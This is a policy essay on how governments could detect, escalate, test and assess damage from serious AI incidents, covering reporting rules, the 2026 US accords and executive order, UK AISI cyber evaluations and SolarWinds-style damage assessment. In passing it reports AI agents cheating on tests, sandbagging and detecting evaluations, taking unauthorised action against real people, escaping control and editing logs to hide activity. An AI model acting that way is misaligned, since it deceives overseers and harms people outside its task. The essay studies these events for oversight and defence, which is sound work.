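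Much of this follows proposals that Wasil and colleagues made for the United States in 2024. They wanted a permanent AI emergency unit to forecast dangerous capabilities and alert national security advisers, and a hotline staffed by people who could recognise an AI emergency. They also proposed regular government interviews with AI company employees and inspectors based inside the companies, as in nuclear power. The hotline matters because, in their loss-of-control scenario, some employees are worried about the system and don't know whom in government to call.

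*When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, a recent essay on LessWrong, proposes eight criteria for deciding when to escalate an incident internationally. Governments would escalate a few kinds of incident immediately, before anyone had confirmed harm. These include theft of model weights, a developer losing control of its system, and AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The reasoning is that there is little time to intervene and no single party can see the whole danger.

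This would correct the main weakness of the American severity scale, but it would also cause more false alarms. The July incident would arguably have qualified, although OpenAI stopped its agents without international help. If governments escalated every such case, officials might soon stop taking the alarms seriously. A sensible compromise would be to start with a simple step, such as a phone call between duty officers, and to keep emergency powers for cases where harm is spreading or nobody can stop the system.

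### Reporting duties and emergency powers

A threshold is useless if the government doesn't hear about the incident. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, compare the main reporting rules in Europe and the United States:

| Rule | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
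| EU Code of Practice | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| California's SB 53 | An incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety incident | 72 hours |

The EU code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they are meeting binding duties under the AI Act. Filing a report under it isn't an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to do so. The two American laws require reports to state authorities, so the White House could still be among the last to learn of an incident. Reporting deadlines also don't help while a developer is unaware that it has anything to report, as OpenAI was for the first nine days of the July incident.

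China already has a national emergency system that it can extend to AI. Its Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases: preparing for and preventing emergencies, watching for early signs, responding, and rebuilding. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security among the things to monitor, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025 a Chinese standards committee issued guidelines that apply the four phases to generative AI and sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity.

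On paper, that is more orderly than the American arrangement. But Zhang and colleagues point out that China's existing AI rules deal mainly with content and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophes. They want regulators to make developers of frontier models state in advance which dangerous capabilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. The warning would then be based on what a model can do, before it does any damage. They compare their proposals to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes, and the proposals would add little to the response phase.

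Britain has broad emergency powers that aren't specific to AI. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make temporary regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. Damage to human welfare includes disruption of energy supplies, money and communications, so a severe AI incident could qualify. Ministers can act before the incident happens if it is imminent, but they must be satisfied that existing laws aren't enough. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. Ministers didn't use these powers even for Covid-19. The Act doesn't require AI developers to report anything, so the government could first learn of an incident from the news.

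### Washington since September 2026

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed a one-page agreement with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is now the administration's term for AI). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX. They promised four layers of control, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) sets out:

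- internal controls to monitor models and keep them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems;
- an internal team to check that the controls work and fix any problems;
- an independent external auditor;
- an independent committee of the board to oversee all this.

Trump called the standards "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, but they don't appear to be legally binding. The auditors will work for the companies, whereas Wasil and colleagues wanted the government to send its own. None of the four layers includes a duty to tell the government when something goes wrong.

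At a meeting on 3 December, the companies committed to forming the internal teams and hiring the auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have their board committees meet by then.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days, until around February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. POLITICO obtained its charter, and according to a Croatian report on it, N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, the force is to find ways for government and industry to prepare for threats and respond to them better. It will also consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to notify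 the government of security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards (Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). In the meantime, it has told laboratories to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

These are the right questions, but the force is set up to study them and make recommendations. When Trump announced the force, he didn't say what authority it would have, and nothing published by then gave it a role in enforcing the Accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. The White House chief of staff can extend its work or hand its functions to another agency.

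The Justice Department has set up its own task force, announced on 5 November. It will coordinate the department's AI investigations and deal with Clayton's group, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The task force focuses mainly on misuse by foreign states, criminals and companies, so it is better suited to a theft of model weights than to a laboratory accident in which nobody meant to break the law.

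If an AI system got out tomorrow, the 2016 procedure would still apply, on the public record, with three lead departments and no commander. Several of the officials involved are new or have more than one job. The White House replaced the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, in November, and its nominee to run CISA was facing trouble in the Senate, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Marco Rubio is both national security adviser and secretary of state, which are separate seats on RAND's simulated committee. Clayton would be the obvious person to turn to because he leads both the intelligence agencies and the new force, but his department's role under the procedure is to supply intelligence, and it cannot give orders to CISA or the FBI.

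### What to tell the public before the cause is known

Officials will usually have to say something before they know who is responsible. If they wrongly blame a foreign government, they may provoke a confrontation with a country whose help they need. RAND's players would have treated a Chinese attack as an act of war. If officials mistakenly call an attack an accident, they give the attacker more time and may have trouble persuading allies later. Warning of a rogue AI too early could cause panic, or encourage people to smash machines as some of RAND's players imagined.

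Saying nothing also has drawbacks. Other victims won't know to check their systems, and people will come up with their own explanations. This autumn, software patches that organisations were installing to fix weaknesses AI had found caused a string of outages at banks, airlines and federal agencies. Anyone who saw a bank and an airline go down in the same week could easily have suspected an attack, and Democrats in Congress complained that the administration was slow to explain the cause clearly.

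Officials in the European exercises found it more useful to give specific, practical information to the organisations most at risk than to issue a broad warning or stay silent. Much of this advice doesn't depend on the cause. A company whose passwords were stolen has to replace them whether the thief was a spy, a criminal or an escaped AI agent. Officials can therefore say early which systems are affected and what their owners should do, while admitting that they don't yet know who is responsible. If they have to name suspects, they should say how confident they are and what evidence would change their minds, so that a later correction doesn't look like a cover-up.

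Under the 2016 plan, the coordination group is also responsible for keeping the government's messages accurate and consistent, but officials may not have formed the group in the first few hours. One group in RAND's exercise pointed out that a rogue AI might also have compromised the phone and internet networks. CISA's new strategy, published in October, includes investment in encrypted emergency communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense* (2026). That would help officials reach one another, but the public would still get its news from ordinary networks.

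## Measuring what the system can do

Once someone is in charge, they need to know how dangerous the system is. The developer will have its own view, but that view may be biased because the developer has a product to sell and may have an accident to explain. If officials can obtain and run the model, they can find out for themselves with a capability evaluation, a structured test of what the model can do.

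### How testers run an evaluation

Testers first choose tasks that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models since November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers cyberattacks, chemistry, biology, political persuasion and how well models act on their own.

The simplest cyber tasks are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the model must break into a test program or machine and retrieve a hidden string of characters. They are easy to run and mark, but each one tests a single skill, while a real attack chains dozens of steps together. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and left out the monitoring that an attacker has to get past.

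Testers then give the model tools and time to work. In a cyber test, it gets a computer with hacking software, a program that lets it act as an agent, and a budget of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Testers usually want a version with its safeguards reduced or turned off, as in OpenAI's July test.

Models perform inconsistently, so testers run each task several times and count the successes. All five models in one AISI study tried to cheat on cyber tasks by using shortcuts or breaking explicit rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Testers therefore have to read through what the model did in each run, not just check whether its answer was correct.

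Testers need a baseline to interpret a model's raw score. AISI reports that people with doctorates or similar experience scored 48% on its chemistry questions and 38% on its biology questions, so a model that gets half the questions right may be doing better than the experts. For cyber tasks, AISI's baseline is how long each task takes an expert. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an 80% success rate on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

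For deciding whether to release a model, the more useful comparison is with what people can already use. The testing company Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra 226 hacking challenges based on real systems. It solved 86, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The difference is a rough measure of what the new model adds. In biology, the comparison can be with people who have only the internet. AISI found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as this group to write a workable laboratory procedure for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

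### What thirty failures show

Finally, testers have to say how confident they are. Officials can easily go wrong here, for example by reporting that a model can't break into a simulated power company because it failed all 30 times it tried.

If the model's true chance of success on each attempt is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^30. This equals 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%. So at 95% confidence, the test rules out only success rates above about 9.5%. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of failing every time.

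| Failures in a row, with no success | Highest success rate the test can't rule out | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | Practically certain |
| 30 | 9.5% | 99.995% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |

The 9.5% is the worst case that fits the evidence, and the true rate could well be zero. An attacker can't always try 100 times, since each failure on a live network may alert the defenders. But someone looking for a flaw in a program can practise on a private copy for as long as they like. Money isn't much of an obstacle. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's hardest range cost $168, so 100 attempts at that price would cost about $17,000.

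### Why a test gives a minimum

The calculation assumes that the attacker uses the model exactly as the testers did. A determined attacker will try to get more out of it than they did, which is the main reason to treat a test result as a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

Testers cap a model's budget of steps, tokens, hours or dollars to keep tests affordable and comparable. AISI explains that these caps used to matter little because models got stuck early. Recent models keep making progress when given a larger budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* showed that raising the caps changes both the measured ability and how fast the most advanced models seem to be improving. Across seven benchmarks, success rates rose by up to 25%, according to The Decoder.

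Better agent software or hints from a human could also raise the score. So can further training by the developer, even when the model's name stays the same. AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview on one range. The earlier version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and the later one in 6 of 10, but with so few attempts the difference could be luck. The later version also completed a second range, which no model had done before, and this is stronger evidence that it was more capable.

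A model might also hold back on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This would be easier if the model knew it was being tested, and models can be good at working that out. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sealed test environment and tried to hide from the agent where it was. AISI reports that the agent still identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was.

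However, a test result is a minimum estimate of a model's ability only under the conditions of the test. A cyber range with no defenders is easier to attack than a well-run company, so a model that takes over the range every time may do much worse against the company. An evaluation can therefore overstate the damage a model would cause even when it understates the model's abilities.

### The June executive order

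The United States set up its own testing by executive order on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify, in consultation with the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.

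The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners". The government and the developer together choose these organisations, which get the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order says that none of this authorises a compulsory licence or approval for new models.

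The 30 days in the order come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may wait longer, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. Thirty days is also a maximum, and a developer could offer much less.

The agencies met their deadline, but the contents of the framework were still confidential on 10 September. On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was final and that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House wouldn't disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The public has the outline in the June order, but doesn't know what the tests are, where the threshold lies or what happens when a model crosses it.

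Only one use of the framework is publicly known. In early September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had submitted its new Astra model and called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI had concluded that GPT-6 Astra met its own "Critical" threshold, which means that with the right tools the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The government's conclusions are not public. Neither side has to publish results or even say that a review took place, so other companies may have taken part without saying so.

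### What Britain publishes

Britain's pre-release testing is also voluntary, but AISI publishes much of what it finds. Its reports on models' cyber abilities are the best public substitute for the NSA's results.

In April, AISI tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. On average it completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its progress was still increasing with the token budget at that limit. It did not complete Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence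 of whether it could attack industrial equipment.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which followed soon afterwards, scored 71.4% on expert-level puzzles, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI had scored Mythos Preview at 73% in April, so officials should give little weight to the roughly three-point gap.

By May AISI was running out of hard puzzles. In February it had estimated that the length of task models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview solved the six longest puzzles, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours, on every attempt and with a deliberately small budget. As AISI acknowledges, six tasks are few, and it had timed experts on only some of them, so it could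 tell that the models had become much better but not by how much.

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. It represents a company doing sensitive research, with separate networks for office staff, administrators and researchers. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no weaknesses planted for the model to find, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found no complete path to the target when it reviewed the design, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The model starts without any login details and must recover the stored, scrambled password of the research network's main administrator.

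AISI expected no model released in 2026 to succeed. In results published on 1 December, two did:

| Range | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, then 3 of 10 in a later report |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
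| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Twelve successes are fairly strong evidence, by the same arithmetic that makes 30 failures weak evidence. They imply, at 95% confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this range is at least 78%. Its median run took 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Without being told how to complete the range, the models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them with experiments and built their own tools.

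AISI also published a long list of reasons for caution. OpenAI's safeguards were off. The network had automatic protection but no security staff to respond to an attack. Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The software lacked the latest security updates. The network was also smaller and tidier than a real company's, with no cloud services or real users.

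The most awkward problem was a misconfigured router, which let the models reach protected internal machines from the start, so they never had to break in from outside. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's admission that this amounted to starting from "a position of assumed compromise". Zero Energy therefore measures what the models can do once they are inside a network, and AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version. If GPT-5.6 Sol ran on the same faulty range, it had the same advantage and still failed, so the comparison between the models would still hold.

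The NCSC's Peter Haigh warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he also thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own. That seems fair, since many real networks are in worse shape than Zero Energy. Haigh also advised organisations to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier, and that advice doesn't depend on the router.

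### Criticism of the American scheme

AISI's disclosure of the router error lets anyone judge how much it matters. If the NSA's benchmark had a similar fault, outsiders would have no way to know. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Developers have a different complaint. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that because the criteria are classified, developers may not know in advance whether a model is over the threshold.

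There is a good case for keeping the test questions secret, since a developer who knew them could train a model to do well or badly on them, but the case for hiding everything else is weaker. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that governments should review powerful models before release, but compares the framework unfavourably with export controls, which have long had public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods classified.

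The comparison is limited because a key's length is easy to check, while a model's hacking ability is unknown until someone tests it, and public tests go out of date quickly. The Last Ones was a landmark in April but had become an easy test by December. The government could still publish what kind of ability triggers a review, how long reviews take and how many models it has examined, without revealing any test questions.

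The Federation proposes bringing in outside assessors from federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. The Federation admits that this would take extra time and resources. The assessors would also be on contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the NSA, whose work they would be checking.

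Others worry that because the scheme is voluntary, careless or hurried developers can stay away, and those are the developers a government would most like to test. The usual reply is that few large companies will want to. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that the order sets no penalty, but that companies outside the scheme may be at a disadvantage when they seek government contracts or early access to other firms' models. De Mooy doubts that the choice is free, given that an export order had already shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days that summer. This pressure probably works on large American companies, but it does little about a foreign developer or one that publishes its weights without asking anybody. The government can still download and test their models after release, as American and British testers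 did with the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July.

The order's focus on cyber is harder to defend. A model could be mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone make a biological weapon, and the order's definition would not cover it. Anthropic said on 10 September that it had shut down several potential attempts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to such weapons, according to CBS News. But models were improving most visibly in cyber, and the NSA has expertise there. Hacking is also easier to measure, because a computer can check whether a break-in worked, whereas a proper test in biology may need volunteers, a laboratory and more than 30 days. Somebody in government still has to do the biology testing, and the obvious candidate is in poor condition.

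### The condition of CAISI

CAISI, now CAISSI, has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and since then the head of its parent institute has also served as acting director. The centre has stopped publishing its research, including its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August Congress began to ask why.

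The budget matters more for staff than for computing. Running a model through Zero Energy costs a few hundred dollars, but designing the range took five months and needed specialists whom AI companies also want to hire. The order gives CAISI no named role. Its parent institute is only consulted, through the Commerce Department, and the NSA makes the decisions. A weak CAISI may therefore do little harm to the classified cyber tests, but it leaves a larger gap in public reporting and in the subjects the order omits.

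Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others reply that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could turn out to be right, but the centre is no longer publishing, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre, and pointed to the Super Intelligence Force and to a study of AI risks that Trump has commissioned from his science advisers. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more funding and support.

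The government needs its own testers even when companies hire outside auditors, mainly because a company can limit what an auditor sees or stop using one whose findings it dislikes. A company can also limit what an official tester sees if access is voluntary, but it doesn't pay the tester's salaries.

### Testing a leaked or seized copy

All of this assumes that the developer will supply a working model, turn off the safeguards and answer questions. After a leak, or when investigators find an AI system on an infected machine, the government may have only the files.

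Testers who have the model's weights can run it as often as their hardware allows, so they can make 300 attempts at a task where they might otherwise make ten. They can also train away refusals and look inside the model as it works. They should try training it further on dangerous tasks, because anyone else with a copy can do the same. Such training may work even if dangerous material was removed from the original training data. In October AISI found that this filtering worked on open-weight protein models but did not necessarily hold up against later training.

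Investigators first need to find out what the files are. A thief may have altered the model or compressed it to run on cheaper chips, and a very large model may be spread over several machines when investigators have seized only one. If the developer is known and willing to help, its engineers can compare the copy with the original in minutes. If not, testers can run standard tests and see which known model the results resemble, though this will more often suggest an answer than confirm it. On an infected machine, the agent software and its instructions matter as much as the weights, since the same model can behave very differently with other tools. Investigators should preserve an untouched copy of everything before they run any of it.

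Without the developer's tools and advice, testers will probably get less out of the model than its makers would, so a failure at a dangerous task is even weaker evidence of safety than usual. A success still fully counts as evidence that the model can do the task. Testers should therefore spend the first hours looking for dangerous things the model can do, and leave proof of what it can't do for later.

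They also need somewhere safe to run it, which is easy to get wrong. AISI had been testing agents with open internet access and some safety filters off. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving the research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI has since tightened its security and ran Zero Energy without internet access.

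Testers working with a seized copy of a self-spreading system have to assume from the start that it will try to escape. They should run it on separate machines with no connection to any other network, and simulate the internet if the tests need it. A simulation will be cruder than the real internet, so isolation will hide some of what the system can do. Testers should accept this limitation because they can correct a low estimate later, whereas another escape, this time from a government laboratory, would give the system more machines to spread to.

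## Checking whether the system reached sensitive data

Testing an AI system shows how well it can break into networks, but not whether it has already read a government's secrets. To find that out, officials need a damage assessment, which is an inquiry into which secrets got out and what harm follows. The assessment depends on evidence of what the system did, and some of that evidence is usually missing.

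### What the American rules require

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Damage Assessments* is a directive that sets the rules for American intelligence agencies. It dates from June 2014, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues New Policy on Leak Damage Assessments*. Agencies must assess the damage whenever they know or suspect that classified intelligence has leaked in a way that may harm national security. They don't have to wait for proof. An assessment has to cover ten things:

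- the information that leaked, including any sources, methods, places or partnerships it reveals;
- the circumstances of the leak;
- its scale, meaning how secret the information was, how much of it leaked, for how long, and how many organisations it affects;
- the actual or potential damage to national security;
- any foreign involvement;
- weaknesses that may have made the leak easier;
- the chance that the information will spread further, and the consequences if it does;
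- further damage that may follow if nobody acts;
- recommendations for preventing a repeat;
- a summary for use in later cases.

If the information came from one agency and affects only that agency, the agency's head runs the damage assessment. Otherwise the affected agencies work together, and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center coordinates them, according to the centre's *Damage Assessments*. An agency can also carry out a narrower "equity review", which identifies what may have leaked, who produced it and whose operations it affects, without analysis or recommendations. An equity review is probably the most anyone can produce in the first few days.

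A federal regulation reproduced by FindLaw requires anyone who knows of a possible loss of classified information to report it immediately. If the information belongs to another agency or a foreign government, the agency that lost it must tell the owner. The agency doesn't normally tell foreign governments which security weaknesses contributed to the loss, though an ally with the same files might want that information to protect its own copy.

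These rules don't quite fit an AI intruder. The directive requires an assessment after an unauthorised disclosure or compromise, but only allows one after unauthorised access. If an agent opened classified files and no unauthorised person saw them, lawyers could argue about which rule applies. Treating the case as a compromise is safer, because somebody may read the agent's records later. The centre's damage assessment records aren't limited to espionage or criminal violations, according to PolicyRisk's *Intelligence Office Tracks National-Security Damage From Classified Leaks*, so a laboratory accident could qualify without proof of a crime.

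### Following the intruder's path

The SolarWinds intrusion of 2020 is the best precedent for this work, because investigators had to trace one intruder through many agencies at once. Federal agencies used Orion, a program made by SolarWinds, to monitor their networks. Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service hid malicious code in Orion updates, which customers then installed.

Investigators begin by listing every system the intruder could have reached. In the SolarWinds breach, the company estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received a compromised update, according to GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), an audit for Congress. The intruders went on to break into the systems of fewer than 100 customers, including nine federal agencies, which they chose for their intelligence value.

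CISA's *Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* sorts networks into those that never had the malicious code, those that had it, and those with evidence that the intruders had followed up. An agency could put itself in the first category only if forensic evidence confirmed that the code had never been there. Even then, its network might not be safe, because the same intruders had got into some networks by guessing passwords.

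The list also has to include systems that never ran the bad software. CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* includes any machine that trusts an affected one or shares an account with it. For an AI agent, investigators would start with the machine it ran on and add every account, key and software tool it could use. An agent that manages someone's email and calendar may reach a lot of data without breaking into anything.

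Preserving the logs is just as urgent, because many systems delete them automatically. In the SolarWinds case, some agencies kept logs for 90 or 180 days and others kept none, although the intruders had been inside for months. Eight of the 12 agencies that gave GAO their lessons from SolarWinds and a second big intrusion said that gaps in their logs and network coverage had kept them from responding quickly. Investigators also need the contents of a machine's working memory, which disappear when the machine is switched off. If the machine was running an AI agent, that memory may include the agent's instructions and the text it was working on. Disconnecting the machine from the network is therefore usually better than switching it off.

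Next, investigators trace the credentials that the intruder could have taken, since each may give access to another system. The Russian intruders sometimes stole a certificate that an organisation's login server used to confirm users' identities to other services. With it they could forge passes that Microsoft's cloud services accepted without a password or a second check, such as a code sent to a phone, so changing everyone's password would not have stopped them. For each stolen credential, investigators need to know which systems it opens, where someone has used it since the theft, and whether it can create further credentials.

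### From reachable to copied

With this map, investigators can distinguish between data the intruder could have reached, data it opened, and data it copied out. People often confuse the three in the first days after an incident.

| Finding | Main evidence | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable | Permissions, shared accounts, network connections | The intruder could have got to the data |
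| Opened | Login records, file and mailbox access logs | The intruder had the data in front of it |
| Copied out | Outgoing traffic, uploads, a copy found elsewhere | Someone else may still have the data after the intruder has gone |

A human spy who opens a file may do as much harm as one who copies it, because the spy can remember the contents. The same is true of an AI agent whose developer records everything it reads. If the agent ran on the developer's machines and opened a file over the internet, the text has already been sent to those machines.

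Sometimes investigators can't make these distinctions from the logs. The Department of Justice responded as if the SolarWinds intruders had access to every email and attachment in the accounts they entered for more than seven months. That assumption covers only what the intruders could reach. When officials judge the harm, they should also assume the intruders read all of it, because a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to break into prosecutors' email and ignore most of it.

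In January 2021, the department first estimated that the intruders had potentially accessed about 3% of its mailboxes. It later revealed that they had entered at least one account in 27 US attorneys' offices, and at least 80% of staff accounts in the four New York offices, as the ABA Journal reported. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because the 3% was a share of the whole department. But anyone who heard only the first figure would not have known how badly the New York prosecutors were affected. Officials should say how many accounts intruders reached and in which offices.

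### What clean logs are worth

Investigators often search the logs and find no sign that data was taken. The more likely it is that the logs would have recorded a theft, the more reassuring this is.

Suppose investigators start with a 20% chance that data was stolen, and that the logs would show a theft 80% of the time. In 1,000 such cases, there would be 200 thefts, 40 of which would not appear in the logs. The logs would also be clean in the 800 cases without a theft. If the logs are clean, the chance of a theft is therefore 40/840, or about 5%. If the logs would show a theft only half the time, 100 thefts would not appear, and the chance would be 100/900, or about 11%.

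If *p* is the chance of a theft before checking the logs and *d* is the chance that the logs would show a theft if one had happened, then the chance of a theft after finding clean logs is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

| Chance that the logs would show a theft | Left after clean logs, starting from 20% | Left after clean logs, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no logs) | 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 11% | 33% |
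| 80% | 5% | 17% |
| 95% | 1% | 5% |

Logs kept for only a short time can miss most thefts. The Justice Department believed that the intruders had access from about 7 May to 27 December 2020, a period of 234 days. An agency with the same exposure might have kept only the last 90 days of logs. If a theft was equally likely on any day, and the logs would show 80% of thefts in the period they covered, they would show only about 31% of thefts overall. If the chance of a theft was 20% before the logs were checked, finding no sign of one would lower it only to about 15%. With 180 days of logs, it would fall to about 9%.

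The weak point is the 80%, which is usually a guess. Investigators can improve on it by using the intruder's methods to copy harmless marked files out of a similar system, then counting how often the copying appears in the logs. An intruder may also edit logs, as OpenAI's agents did in July, so investigators should use a lower figure for any log it could have changed.

### Judging the harm and changing what can be changed

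A 5% chance of a leak matters far more for a list of informants than for a canteen menu. If replacing something that may have leaked costs *C* and would prevent harm of *H*, it is worth doing when the chance of a leak is greater than *C*/*H*. At 5%, it is worth doing when the harm would be more than 20 times the cost.

Passwords and encryption keys nearly always pass this test, so officials should replace them without waiting for the full assessment. Plans are a harder case, because a military unit can change its route in a day but redesigning a network or a weapon may take years. Human sources are the worst case, because an agency can't change an informant's past. It can warn the informant or move them abroad, but a sudden disappearance may confirm a foreign service's suspicions.

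Officials have to remove the intruder before they replace most of these secrets, or it may read the new ones. CISA warned that removing the SolarWinds intruders would require agencies to disconnect their networks from the internet for three to five days. Agencies with evidence of follow-up activity had until 16 July 2021 to finish. The group coordinating the government's response had dissolved in April, which suggests that a crisis team may not last as long as the clean-up.

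Repairs can also go wrong. In November 2026 the NSA's internal network, which holds classified information, went offline while the agency was urgently fixing flaws that AI had helped find in PHP, a programming language that most websites use. The agency had to stagger arrival times for some staff, according to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*. The NSA said its critical work continued. But if an assessment led several agencies to rush repairs at once, it could do more harm than a minor leak.

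Secrecy slows all this down. During the SolarWinds response, officials told GAO that investigators, intelligence agencies and companies had difficulty sharing information, partly because the material was classified at different levels. The problem would probably be worse in an AI incident, because the developer may hold much of the evidence and few of its engineers may have the clearance to see the rest.

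### Where an AI system may keep the data

After an AI incident, investigators have to look for copied files, as they would after a conventional theft, and also for data that no longer looks like a file.

The most obvious place to check is the agent's record of its work. Everything an agent reads becomes part of the text that the model processes, and the developer may store that text for days or years. Some agents also keep notes for later tasks, so a password from one job may turn up in another. The developer's staff, its cloud provider and any contractor who reviews the agent's work may be able to read these records.

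If one agent reads a secret and passes it to others, deleting the first agent's records achieves very little. Investigators need to trace each message to its recipients and check what those recipients did with it. OpenAI's agents sent one another a great many messages before anyone stopped them in July, and the scope of that incident widened over the following weeks, which suggests how long this tracing can take.

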